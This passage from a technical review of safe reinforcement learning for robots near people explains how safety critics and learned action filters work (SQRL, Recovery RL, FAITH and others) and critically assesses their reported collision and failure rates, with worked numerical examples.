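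Suppose the gripper is heading for someone's forearm and will hit it in three steps, because neither the policy nor the person will change course. With γ = 0.8, we can work backwards from the contact:

- At the moment of contact: Q = 1
- One step before: Q = 0 + 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8
- Two steps before: Q = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Three steps before: Q = 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512

Both methods compare this value with a threshold ε. In one of their navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3. With these settings, an inevitable collision counts as too risky from five steps away (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but not from six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). In a maze task they used γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, which gives only two steps of warning.

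Suppose instead that the person pulls her forearm away in the last step three times out of four. One step before the possible contact, Q is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and two steps earlier it is 0.128. Both values are below 0.3, so the filter lets the arm continue all the way, even though the arm will hit her one time in four.

Q therefore combines how likely a collision is with how soon it would happen. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability of a collision in the rest of the episode, which is easier to interpret. But Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too high, the critic assigns high risk to so much of the space that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

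The expectation in the formula is unknown in practice, so a neural network learns Q from recorded steps. Each record contains a state, an action, the next state and the label c. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. A recorded collision first raises the estimate for the step just before it, and further training passes the increase back to earlier steps. Recovery RL trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate to guard against underestimating the risk.

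### SQRL: practise where failure is cheap

SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) divides training into two phases. In *pre-training*, the robot learns an easier task in a place where failures do little harm. In *fine-tuning*, it learns the real task while the critic blocks risky actions.

During pre-training, the system goes through the following cycle:

1. It draws actions from the policy and discards those whose estimated risk exceeds ε.
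2. Among the rest, it prefers actions just below ε, because these provide the most information about where the boundary of safe behaviour lies.
3. It trains the policy on all its stored experience, using soft actor-critic.
4. It collects a few new episodes with the latest policy and uses them to train the critic.

The critic trains on recent episodes because old ones can make it too pessimistic. In an early episode, the robot may move carefully and then lurch into an obstacle because its policy is still nearly random. A critic trained on this episode will assign a high risk to the careful movement as well. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore define the risk for a policy that already keeps to the threshold. Their implementation, however, calculates the training target with unfiltered actions, because the early critic rejected most safe actions.

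In fine-tuning, the system again samples several actions, removes those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's probabilities. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could still earn in that episode. A Lagrangian term also trains the policy to propose fewer risky actions. The published fine-tuning procedure updates the policy but not the critic.

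Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk stays below ε throughout fine-tuning, under assumptions that they make only for the proof. They assume that the critic is exact and that the pre-training data cover every state and action that occurs later. They also assume that a safe action always exists and that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.

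This last assumption does not suit work near people. With the default ε of 0.1, it rules out the case of a person who moves into the arm's path one time in fifty. The filter would allow that 2 per cent risk every time it arose, and the total risk would grow over a shift, as it does with a probabilistic shield that checks each action separately.

#### Lava, falls and a dropped cube

All three tests of SQRL were in simulation. In one, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two pits of lava or take a longer route around them. It used the bridge with a threshold of 0.2 and went around with 0.05, so the threshold controlled how much risk it took. In another test, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to speed up to 0.4. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand had to turn a cube further than in pre-training without dropping it.

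Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with ordinary soft actor-critic and four earlier safe-RL methods, including constrained policy optimisation. The SQRL agent fell into the lava in 1 per cent of attempts during fine-tuning. With SQRL, the walking robot fell about 5 per cent of the time, roughly a third as often as without a safety critic. The hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but the policy without a safety critic was better at turning it.

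These reductions are useful for a robot that can get up after a fall, but a failure rate of 5 per cent would be far too high for a robot arm working beside a person. The tests involved no people or physical robots.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest several ways to pre-train, such as using a simulator, moving the robot slowly, learning from records of past accidents, or having a human present. That human is presumably a supervisor, but when a robot's task involves working near people, the human is the person a failure would hurt.

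### Recovery RL: a second policy for dangerous moments

SQRL trains a single policy to do the task and to avoid failure, and these aims often conflict. Recovery RL gives each aim its own policy. The *task policy* learns only to earn reward, and the *recovery policy* learns only to reduce risk. At every step, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is at or below ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action for that step.

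Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version learns to predict how the scene will change, compares many action sequences, and starts the one with the lowest total risk.

The researchers first train the critic and the recovery policy on *offline data*, which they record before the robot starts learning its task. The data must include failures but need not show the task, so the researchers caused failures on purpose. For navigation, they started the robot in different places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided the gripper towards the target block and added random noise to its movements, which made it likely to knock blocks over.

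| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze with known position | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze with camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Pulling out a block | 20,000 | 363 |
| Pulling out a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 |
| Physical surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

The method did much worse without this pre-training. Turning off the later updates to the critic and recovery policy hurt performance less. In the first block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. If violations were as frequent in those steps as in the full set, about 18 of the steps involved toppled blocks. Researchers could not deliberately let a robot hit a person even that few times to collect training data.

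#### Which action gets the credit

While the robot learns its task, the system keeps updating the critic and both policies. It stores each step twice, once for the critic with the action the robot carried out, and once for the task policy with the action that policy *proposed*, even if the recovery policy replaced it.

Recovery RL relabels the executed action as the one the task policy proposed, so the proposed action gets credit for the reward. The review of shielding recommends the opposite, crediting the substituted action. Recovery RL's value for the proposed action is correct for the combined system, where proposing that action leads to a recovery movement, but it would be false without the recovery policy. In the tests, the robot rarely completed its task without this relabelling. The task policy could otherwise keep proposing an unsafe action, because its training data never linked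 that proposal to the result.

#### Six simulations and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with SQRL, a fixed collision penalty, three other methods that include risk in the training objective, and a policy without any constraint. All the methods with a critic used the same offline data. The team ran each simulated experiment ten times and scored it as

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

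counted over the whole of training. By this score, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times as efficient as the next best method.

Very different records can get the same score. A robot with 999 successes and 49 violations scores 20, and so does one with 19 successes and no violations. If each violation is a blow to a person, most people would prefer the second robot. The researchers tuned every method to maximise this score, so none of them was set up to avoid violations above all else. They also report successes and violations separately, and in the first block task the model-based version had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

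The task closest to working near a person had a second arm that moved back and forth through the workspace on a regular cycle. It was the only simulated task in which Recovery RL had a clearly lower success rate than the next best method. In the block task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already in control in 95 per cent of violations with the model-free version and 98 per cent with the model-based one. In those cases, the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure.

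With the moving arm, these figures fell to 55 and 27 per cent, so in the model-based version the critic had rated the action as safe in nearly three out of four violations. Critic errors may have caused even more of the violations, because a warning that comes too late counts as a failure of the recovery policy. A person's movements would probably be harder for a critic to learn, because they are less regular than those of an arm on a fixed cycle.

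The physical tests used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. It had to bring the tip of its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. The team ran each method three times. Recovery RL was about three times as efficient as the next best method, but the team compared it only with a Lagrangian method and the unconstrained policy. The recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the critic failed to detect the danger each time.

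Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could call a human supervisor when a good recovery policy is hard to learn. Calling a supervisor would help in the block task, where the critic usually gave a warning, but not in this physical task. No person was in the workspace in any test the paper describes.

### Overestimating the risk on purpose

A robot that searches for high-reward actions with low estimated risk will tend to find the places where the critic's estimate is too low. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to prevent this by making the critic overestimate risk. They add a term to the critic's training loss:

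α ( E[Q(s, a) for recorded actions] − E[Q(s, a) for the policy's actions] )

Because training minimizes the loss, this term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers those for actions already in the data. It therefore increases the estimated risk of actions that the policy would choose but the robot has rarely tried. The weight α controls the size of the effect.

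The method also adjusts its threshold to recent experience:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the last round of training)

where χ is the permitted failure rate. If the robot failed more often than permitted in the last round, ε is negative and no action passes. The robot then takes the least risky of up to 100 candidate actions. A separate limit keeps each new policy close to the previous one, so that the critic's estimates do not become outdated too quickly.

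Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested their method only in simulation, on five tasks that did not involve people. A point-shaped agent and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it and, in a separate task, without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They compared the conservative critic with constrained policy optimisation, a fixed penalty, unconstrained RL, and a critic that used several networks to estimate its own uncertainty. The conservative critic had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods and similar or better task performance.

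Failures occurred even with χ set to zero, especially during roughly the first 500 episodes, when the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues explain that some failures are unavoidable if the robot learns entirely online and its only safety signal is a label that appears after a failure, because the critic needs a few failures to learn from.

The extra term also compares actions only in states already in the data. It can raise the estimated risk of an untried movement when the person is in a familiar posture, but it does not raise the estimate for postures absent from the data.

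### The same place can be safe for one policy and dangerous for another

A safety critic estimates the risk for a particular policy, because the recursion includes a′, that policy's next action. A random driver close to a wall will often hit it, even where a skilled driver could pass at low risk. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters with a simulated robot that drives around obstacles in Safety Gym.

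They compared three ways to estimate danger. One critic learned from a robot that moved at random, and another from a recovery policy that was learning to avoid obstacles. The third measure was the distance to the nearest obstacle. The critic from random movement led to more reward and fewer violations than either alternative, and the critic from the recovery policy did worst.

Maps of the estimated risk suggest a reason. The estimates from random movement fell evenly in all directions with distance from an obstacle, whereas those from the recovery policy were uneven. A policy that avoids obstacles well may rarely hit anything even from close by, so its critic may underestimate the risk under a less careful task policy. Distance alone did worse than the best critic, probably because it doesn't account for the action. A robot about to drive away from an obstacle is in less danger than one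 at the same distance about to drive towards it.

SQRL's designers had the opposite problem, since early random behaviour made their critic too pessimistic. The tasks may explain the difference. A robot that drives at random often misses the obstacles, but a four-legged robot that moves its legs at random will soon fall from almost any position, so nearly every state looks dangerous. For an arm beside a person, a critic would learn many ways the arm could hit her from random movements. It would learn less about the risk of a purposeful policy, which might approach her hand far more often than random movements would.

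#### Two policies that pull in opposite directions

Wang and colleagues also saw robots get stuck switching between the two policies, even after training had converged. If an obstacle lies directly between the robot and its goal, the task policy drives forward until the risk exceeds the threshold, and the recovery policy then drives back. Once the risk has fallen, the task policy drives forward again, and the robot may repeat this indefinitely. An arm that jerks back and forth in front of someone's face would be unpleasant to work with, even if it never touched them.

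Their remedy is an extra reward for agreeing with the recovery policy when the risk is high:

b = α f(Q(s, a)) ⟨a, a_rec⟩

The function f rises from near 0 at low risk to 1 at high risk. The last factor is the dot product of the proposed action and the recovery action, which is positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. The task policy therefore loses reward for moving towards danger, even before a violation occurs.

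Wang and colleagues switched off the recovery policy after training to see how safely the task policies acted without it. The policy trained without any protection had an average cost of 15.8. Training with the recovery policy reduced this to 8.0, and adding the extra reward reduced it to between 4.3 and 5.8, depending on the choice of f. The task policies had therefore learned some caution themselves, and rewards were similar in all cases. The team still recommends keeping the recovery policy during training because the extra reward alone gave less protection.

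### A later comparison and the cost of a warm-up

Zhang and colleagues included Recovery RL in SafeRL-Kit, their set of safe-RL methods and test tasks. Readers can use their figures to compare violations during training with those that remain afterwards. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation.

| Task | Unconstrained, after training | Recovery RL, during training | Recovery RL, after training | Lagrangian, after training |
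|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking below a speed limit | 95.3 | 8.3 | 15.1 | 27.2 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 16.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Flying along a path | 48.4 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Driving around hazards | 5.4 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Pushing a cube with an arm | 12.6 | 6.2 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Recovery RL did well at balancing the pole and pushing the cube. On the two driving tasks, it had only about a quarter fewer violations than the unconstrained policy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to errors in the critic's estimates, and they also mention robots getting stuck at the edge of the safe region.

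The pole-balancing row shows why a method that learns near people should not be judged by its final policy alone. Violations had almost disappeared by the end of training, but they occurred in one of every six steps overall. Part of the reason is a *warm-up*, a period when the critic learns but does not block anything, because its first estimates would be too inaccurate to use. The toolkit sets the warm-up ratio to 0.2, which would leave the robot without protection for the first fifth of training.

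The comparison is somewhat unfair to Recovery RL. The original version pretrains its critic on offline data, whereas this one appears to rely on the warm-up instead. Zhang and colleagues also use γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1 on every task. Under the recursion, a state then counts as too risky if a violation is certain to occur within 229 steps, compared with at most eight steps in the original experiments.

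The same paper's own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, also uses a learned critic. It trains the policy with a penalty for estimated risk above the threshold, then adjusts each action up to 20 times in small amounts to lower the risk. On the speed-limit task, it still violated the limit in 0.6 per cent of steps. A critic can therefore be useful even if switching to a recovery policy works poorly.

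### Zero collisions in 300 episodes

Suppose a team finishes training, fixes the policy, and records 300 episodes beside a person without a collision. If the true collision rate per episode is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

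A robot that hits someone in one episode out of a hundred would pass this test about one time in twenty. For n episodes without a collision, the limit is roughly 3/n. A single collision in the 300 episodes would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

As with the robust shield, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of episodes. The count also has to restart whenever a learned policy changes. Because the policy changes constantly during fine-tuning, episodes from that stage provide little evidence about the final version.

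Rare failures also make the critic hard to train. If a robot hits someone once in 1,000 episodes, it would need about 649,000 episodes to collect as many violations as the surgical robot's offline data contained. As the robot becomes safer, the critic has fewer new violations to learn from, so researchers have to provoke or simulate failures.

### When the simulated person is wrong

One possible solution is to pre-train in simulation, where the robot can hit a simulated person thousands of times without hurting anyone. Fine-tuning on the real robot then starts with a critic that has already learned from failures. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest their approach for moving from simulation to real robots. Their results offer some support, since their simulated walking robot coped with a 25 per cent increase in foot friction after pre-training. But a person's behaviour is much harder to describe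 than friction, which is a single number that engineers can measure and vary.

The expectation in the recursion averages over everything that might happen next, including what the person does. Suppose the simulated person pulls her hand away 19 times out of 20 when the gripper is one step from touching it. With γ = 0.8, the critic learns a risk of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A real colleague who is looking at a screen may pull her hand away only half the time, which makes the true value 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy should take over, but the critic still estimates 0.04, so the arm continues.

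Such an error can be large. In Yao and colleagues' crowd experiments, robots trained among cooperative people collided with people who ignored them in almost half of all episodes. Engineers can simulate a wider range of people, but the critic then learns an average. If one simulated person in ten never moves away and the others always do, the critic's estimate is 0.08, while the true value for the inattentive person is 0.8. The critic can tell the two kinds of people apart only if its inputs include something that distinguishes them, such as the direction of their gaze.

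Another way to avoid harm is to count entry into a safety zone as the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues did something similar in an additional test that required the surgical robot to keep out of an invisible zone in the middle of its workspace. They collected 10,000 steps of offline data, and Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than the two alternatives. The zone was empty, so the robot could enter it without damaging anything. A zone around a person's arm would move with the arm, though, so the training data would still need realistic human movement.

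*Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) adapts SQRL's critic to arms that move around machinery, workpieces and human workers. It estimates the risk separately for the robot's body and its tool, and uses the higher value. It represents these scenes with random obstacles, some still and some moving. Random movement keeps the robot from relying on people to step aside, but it leaves out the patterns in human movement that were a reason to learn the risk.

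Recovery RL continues to update its critic on the real robot, so it can correct a wrong estimate. But if only contact is labeled unsafe, the strongest evidence that the simulated person was too cooperative comes from the robot hitting a real person.

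## A learned safety filter on a humanoid robot: FAITH

If every other check fails, an arm bolted to a table can stop, and someone who bumps into a stationary arm is unlikely to get hurt. A two-legged robot can't safely do the same, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, the safety engineer Michele Silva warns that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Some models weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

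### Why stopping may not be safe

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the *fail-passive gap*. The emergency stop on an ordinary machine cuts the power through two monitored switches. In the Siemens reference design they cite, these switches have about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. On a humanoid, the balancing policy has to do the same job, and nobody has established how often it fails.

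A humanoid also needs time to stop. If it brakes too hard, it may tip over, and if one foot is in the air, it first has to finish the step. Ding and colleagues found that a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. Detection and radio transmission bring the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, and the robot may also be moving towards them. The team also cut the robot's communication link 12 times, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill. With only 12 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

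A humanoid robot can reach states from which it can no longer stop upright. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise these states, so that the robot can begin stopping before it reaches one. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping policy and tested it on a simulated G1 from 179,650 starting states based on recorded human motion. The robot stopped upright in 96.4 per cent of cases. In a separate test, they triggered the stop at the most dangerous moment of each movement, and the robot failed in all 30 trials of the movements with the highest danger scores.

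### When harm is unavoidable

A hard push can create the same problem when a person is nearby. Suppose the push sends the robot towards someone standing one step away. To stay upright, the robot has to put a foot where she is standing. If it doesn't, it falls. After a strong enough push, some part of the robot may hit her whichever way it moves.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned safety filter for such cases. In its simplest test, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 metre of the centre. (The paper gives no units, so metres and seconds are for illustration.) The point can speed up or brake by at most 1 metre per second squared, so from a speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop. At 0.9 metres per second, that is about 0.4 metres. If the point is moving outward at that speed and starts braking 0.5 metres from the centre, it stops at about 0.9 metres. If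 it starts braking at 0.8 metres, it stops at about 1.2 metres, even though it is still inside the limit when it starts braking.

The second starting state is *infeasible*, meaning no sequence of actions can prevent a violation. The robot's actions still affect how large the violation is. Full braking limits the overshoot to 20 centimetres, while coasting for half a second before braking would add another 45. FAITH therefore aims to collect as much reward as possible without a violation in feasible states, and to keep the worst harm as small as possible in infeasible ones.

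### The worst harm still to come

FAITH needs a measure of harm, h(s), which is negative while the robot is outside a protected space and positive once it is inside. For the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues cover the robot's 31 links with points and set h(s) to the deepest penetration by any point. A value of −0.3 means the robot is 30 centimetres clear of the space, and 0.05 means it is 5 centimetres inside.

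The safety critic estimates the highest value of h from now on:

Q(s, a) = max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

Suppose the robot's hand is 6 centimetres from the protected space and will end up 5 centimetres inside it whatever the robot does. Then Q is 0.05 at every step until the hand reaches that point.

The minimum in the formula means that FAITH's critic scores an action as if the robot will respond as well as possible afterwards. Its estimate is therefore meant not to depend on the task policy, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiments the estimated risk depended heavily on which policy had produced the training data. The critic needs a second network, the *backup actor*, to find the best next action. If that network misses a good escape, the critic overestimates the harm.

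The critics in SQRL and Recovery RL estimate a discounted collision probability, which is lower when a collision is less likely or further in the future but doesn't reflect how severe it would be. FAITH's value instead measures the depth of an intrusion, regardless of its probability and, ideally, of how far in the future it is.

The ideal value is hard to learn, however. As *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, repeated updates with this formula are not guaranteed to settle on a single answer, so researchers add a discount. FAITH's training target is

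y = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), Q(s′, μ(s′)) }

where μ(s′) is the backup actor's choice. At each step, the first term mixes in a little of the robot's present clearance, which makes a distant intrusion look less serious. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot makes 50 decisions per second. It is sliding at 1 metre per second towards an unavoidable intrusion of 5 centimetres, where it will come to rest. Under this formula, Q becomes positive only 0.44 seconds before the robot gets there. Until then, the critic rates a hopeless state as safe. A γ closer to 1 gives an earlier warning, and Long and colleagues use 0.999999 for a similar value.

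Long and colleagues trained a probability critic and a worst-case critic on the same stopping problem. The two scored 0.971 and 0.969 at telling stoppable states from unstoppable ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The choice between them therefore made little difference, at least for that task. The robot tries to stop upright only if both critics classify its state as stoppable, because the team considers it worse to attempt a stop that can't succeed than to give up on one that could.

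### A filter that also works when nothing is safe

FAITH's filter is a network that takes the state and the task policy's proposed action, a, and outputs a corrected action, ã. Training minimises

‖ã − a‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, ã) + δ)

As in SAGE's soft filter, the first term keeps the correction small and the second penalises unsafe actions, with a weight λ that rises during training. Here an action counts as unsafe if its predicted worst harm is above −δ, where δ is a safety margin.

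If no action is safe, the second term is positive for all of them. A large λ then makes the filter choose an action with nearly the lowest predicted harm. Recovery RL switches to a second policy when the risk is too high, but FAITH uses the same network throughout. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most

D² / λ

where D is the largest possible distance between two actions. If a robot has one joint whose commands range from −1 to 1, D² is 4, and a λ of 1,000 limits the excess to 0.004, or 4 millimetres. With 29 such joints, D² is 116 and the limit is almost 12 centimetres. The proof also assumes that the filter minimises its loss perfectly, which a trained network does only approximately.

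The filter takes a single pass through a network, so it can correct the robot's joint commands 50 times a second. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for safer footholds with a full physics simulation while a four-legged robot walks. On the real robot, each search took about 200 to 400 milliseconds, and a person can walk 64 centimetres in 400 milliseconds. In simulation, a more thorough search often led to more collisions, because the plan was out of date by the time it was ready.

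#### Training on task reward alone

The task policy trains with the filter switched on and receives no penalty for proposing unsafe actions. It learns from the results of the corrected actions. Oh and colleagues proved that the best policy with a perfect filter is also the best safe policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that their learned filter is not perfect, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the finished robot.

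In a Safety Gym task where a simulated car drives in a circle, training the policy without the filtered dynamics reduced its return from 19.2 to 9.0 and its safety rate from 100 to 98.4 per cent.

Engineers using FAITH must still choose a weight for safety, λ. On the line task, using a quarter of the usual maximum λ reduced the safety rate from 100 to 0.01 per cent. But λ now weighs safety only against staying close to the proposed action, so engineers can set it high with little loss of return. Doubling it lowered the return by less than 1 per cent on the line task and by about 7 per cent for the car.

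### Results on a line, in a car and on a humanoid

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with four other approaches. The first subtracts a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. The second is a primal-dual method, a form of the Lagrangian approach. The third alternates between improving the reward and reducing violations. The fourth uses a control barrier function with a *reduced-order model*, a simplified description that ignores most of the robot's mechanics.

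In the line task, the reward encouraged the point to move outside the limit. From feasible starts, FAITH had no violations and earned more reward than any other method that had none. The primal-dual method's results varied widely between training runs. From the 350 infeasible starts, FAITH's average overshoot was 0.15, as low as those of a controller calculated from the exact equations and a fixed penalty with a weight of 100. In the car task, FAITH was the only method without violations.

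The humanoid experiments used a simulated G1 that had to keep out of protected areas of the floor. In Walking-Avoid, the robot had to follow a commanded speed and direction. In Push-Avoid, it was also pushed at the start. The barrier method treated the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly, and corrected only the walking command. Its setting α determines how quickly the robot may approach a protected area. The table shows the results over 4,096 trajectories per task, where "safe" means that no part of the robot entered a protected area.

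| Method | Walking: safe | Walking: return | Push: safe | Push: return | Push: mean worst intrusion when every method failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 | 0.253 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 | 0.172 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 | 0.175 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 | 0.165 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 116 | 0.166 |
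| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 | 0.153 |

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH was safe in 99.95 per cent of trajectories and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. Two settings of the barrier method were equally safe but kept only 86 and 90 per cent. With α = 1, the barrier method earned almost the same return as FAITH but had about 12 unsafe trajectories, compared with FAITH's two. FAITH offers the best combination of safety and return, but the barrier method, which is much simpler, comes close when the robot is only walking.

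After a push, FAITH was safe in about 38 more trajectories than the best barrier setting, a slight lead. The published spread covers variation between trajectories, not between training runs, so the lead might not hold in a second run. The difference in behaviour is clearer. With FAITH, the robot recovered its balance after a light push and fell away from the protected area after a strong one. These falls are why its return was so low. The barrier method cannot plan such a fall because its model does not include balance.

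The reward penalised contact forces on the robot, especially on its head and hands, which encouraged the robot to protect these parts as it fell. It contained no term for falling away from people.

Zhang and colleagues left the penalty and primal-dual methods out of the humanoid table. They say they did so because these methods performed poorly on the humanoid, but they give no figures. The evidence that FAITH beats these methods therefore comes only from the tests with a point on a line and a simulated car.

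### Boxes in place of a person

No person took part in the tests. In simulation, the protected areas stood for the space people might occupy, and on a real G1, the team used boxes. The robot regained its balance beside the boxes after a lighter push and fell away from them after a stronger one. These runs are demonstrations, and the paper gives no count of attempts or failures.

Unlike a box, a person may also try to catch a falling robot or jump out of its way. FAITH's formula uses the best action available to the robot but has no term for what the person might do. The critic could learn from simulated people who move, but the paper mentions no such training.

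A more basic problem is that FAITH measures harm only by how far the robot enters the protected space, ignoring its speed, its weight and the part of the body it hits. If the robot could either push a hand 10 centimetres into the space slowly or let its torso fall 5 centimetres into it, the filter would choose the fall, even though the hand might only nudge a person and the torso might seriously injure them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation leaves out the severity of impacts and human injury. Since FAITH accepts any harm function, engineers could replace depth with an estimate of contact force, but the critic would then have to learn how hard each fall hits a human body.

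FAITH also counts a fall as safe as long as the robot stays out of the protected area. That makes sense if the only aim is to protect people, but it requires the robot to know where everyone is. The real robot's laser scanner updates 10 times a second, and a person can walk 16 centimetres between two scans, about the same as the mean worst intrusion in the table if that figure is in metres. The simulated robot received exact distances, and the team did not measure how sensor noise or delays affect the real one.

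Even in simulation, two unsafe trajectories in 4,096 are compatible with a true rate of about one in 650. Zhang and colleagues describe the critic's output as a "practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate".

### A critic that looks half a second ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) narrow the question to whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a failure. They label each recorded step "safe" if no failure follows within H steps and "unsafe" otherwise. A distant failure counts for less in training than an imminent one, because the robot might still have avoided it. They train five critics on these labels, and the system relies mainly on the more pessimistic ones.

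The action shield, a learned safety filter in this report's terms, then approximates the critic near the proposed action by a straight line. This reduces safety to a single condition, gᵀã ≥ c, where g is the direction in which a change of action improves predicted safety fastest. The corrected action is

ã = a + g · max(0, c − gᵀa) / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

where σ measures how much the five critics disagree and λ is a fixed weight, set to 1,000. Without the σ term, this is the smallest change that satisfies the condition. Disagreement makes the correction smaller, but with such a high λ this matters only when g is close to zero. In that case the critics have found hardly any action that would help, and the robot may carry out much of what the policy proposed. FAITH would still look for the least harmful action there. An additional training loss pulls the policy towards the corrected actions, so that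 it relies less on the filter.

All the tests used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and involved no people. The robot learned to walk on flat ground. Ju and colleagues then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random errors in its commands or sudden disturbances to its body and joints. With FAITH, the learner generally completed more episodes than it did without a filter or with a learned control barrier function. The paper shows these results only as curves.

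The critics also gave earlier warnings than the fall predictor from SafeFall, a previous system for humanoids. On flat ground, they warned about 30 steps (0.6 seconds) before a failure, compared with 12 steps (0.24 seconds) for SafeFall's predictor. They missed fewer failures (8 per cent compared with 17 per cent) but raised more false alarms (7 per cent compared with 2 per cent).

Of the look-ahead horizons tested, 25 steps (half a second) worked best overall. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious. The appendix lists a horizon of 5 steps among the settings, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results.

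Half a second may be enough for a four-legged robot to regain its footing, but the G1 humanoid in Ding and colleagues' tests took up to a second to stop. A critic with a half-second horizon could therefore predict a collision too late for the G1 to stop without falling.

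## Planning for a person who reacts: SHARP and the Deception Game

FAITH's safety critic estimates the harm that remains if the robot acts as well as it can, but its formula has no term for what the person does. Haimin Hu, Kensuke Nakamura and Jaime Fisac worked on two methods that add such a term. SHARP infers what a person intends and plans around it. The Deception Game treats the person as an opponent who may try to mislead the robot. In both, the robot is a simulated car.

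Suppose an automated car is about to overtake a driver who is looking at a phone. A shield that allows for every possible swerve will brake or steer hard whenever the cars get close, although the driver nearly always stays in lane. These frequent interventions waste time and make the ride less comfortable. A car that relies on a probabilistic prediction of the driver's path will overtake smoothly, but it can fail whenever the driver does something unlikely. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) describe both problems in *SHARP*.

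### Escaping a pursuer

SHARP and the Deception Game both build on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a robot can stay safe whatever another party does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains it as a game between two aircraft, in which one pilot tries to avoid a collision and the other tries to cause one. The *backward reachable set* contains every state from which the second pilot can bring the aircraft too close together, however well the first one flies, and the safe set contains all other states.

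A pursuit along a corridor is simple enough to work out by hand. A person runs at 2 metres per second towards a robot cart, which can accelerate away from her at 2 metres per second squared. From a standstill, the cart needs one second to match her speed. She covers 2 metres in that time and the cart covers 1, so it escapes only if the gap was more than 1 metre at the start. If the cart is already moving away at speed v, the smallest gap it can guarantee is

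V = gap − (2 − v)²/4

for any v up to 2. A cart moving away at 1 metre per second needs a gap of only 25 centimetres, but one moving *towards* her at that speed needs 2.25 metres. The safe set therefore depends on speed as well as distance, and its edge is where V equals zero.

Few robots have such a neat formula. A computer usually has to find V by working backwards through the equation

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(x′) }

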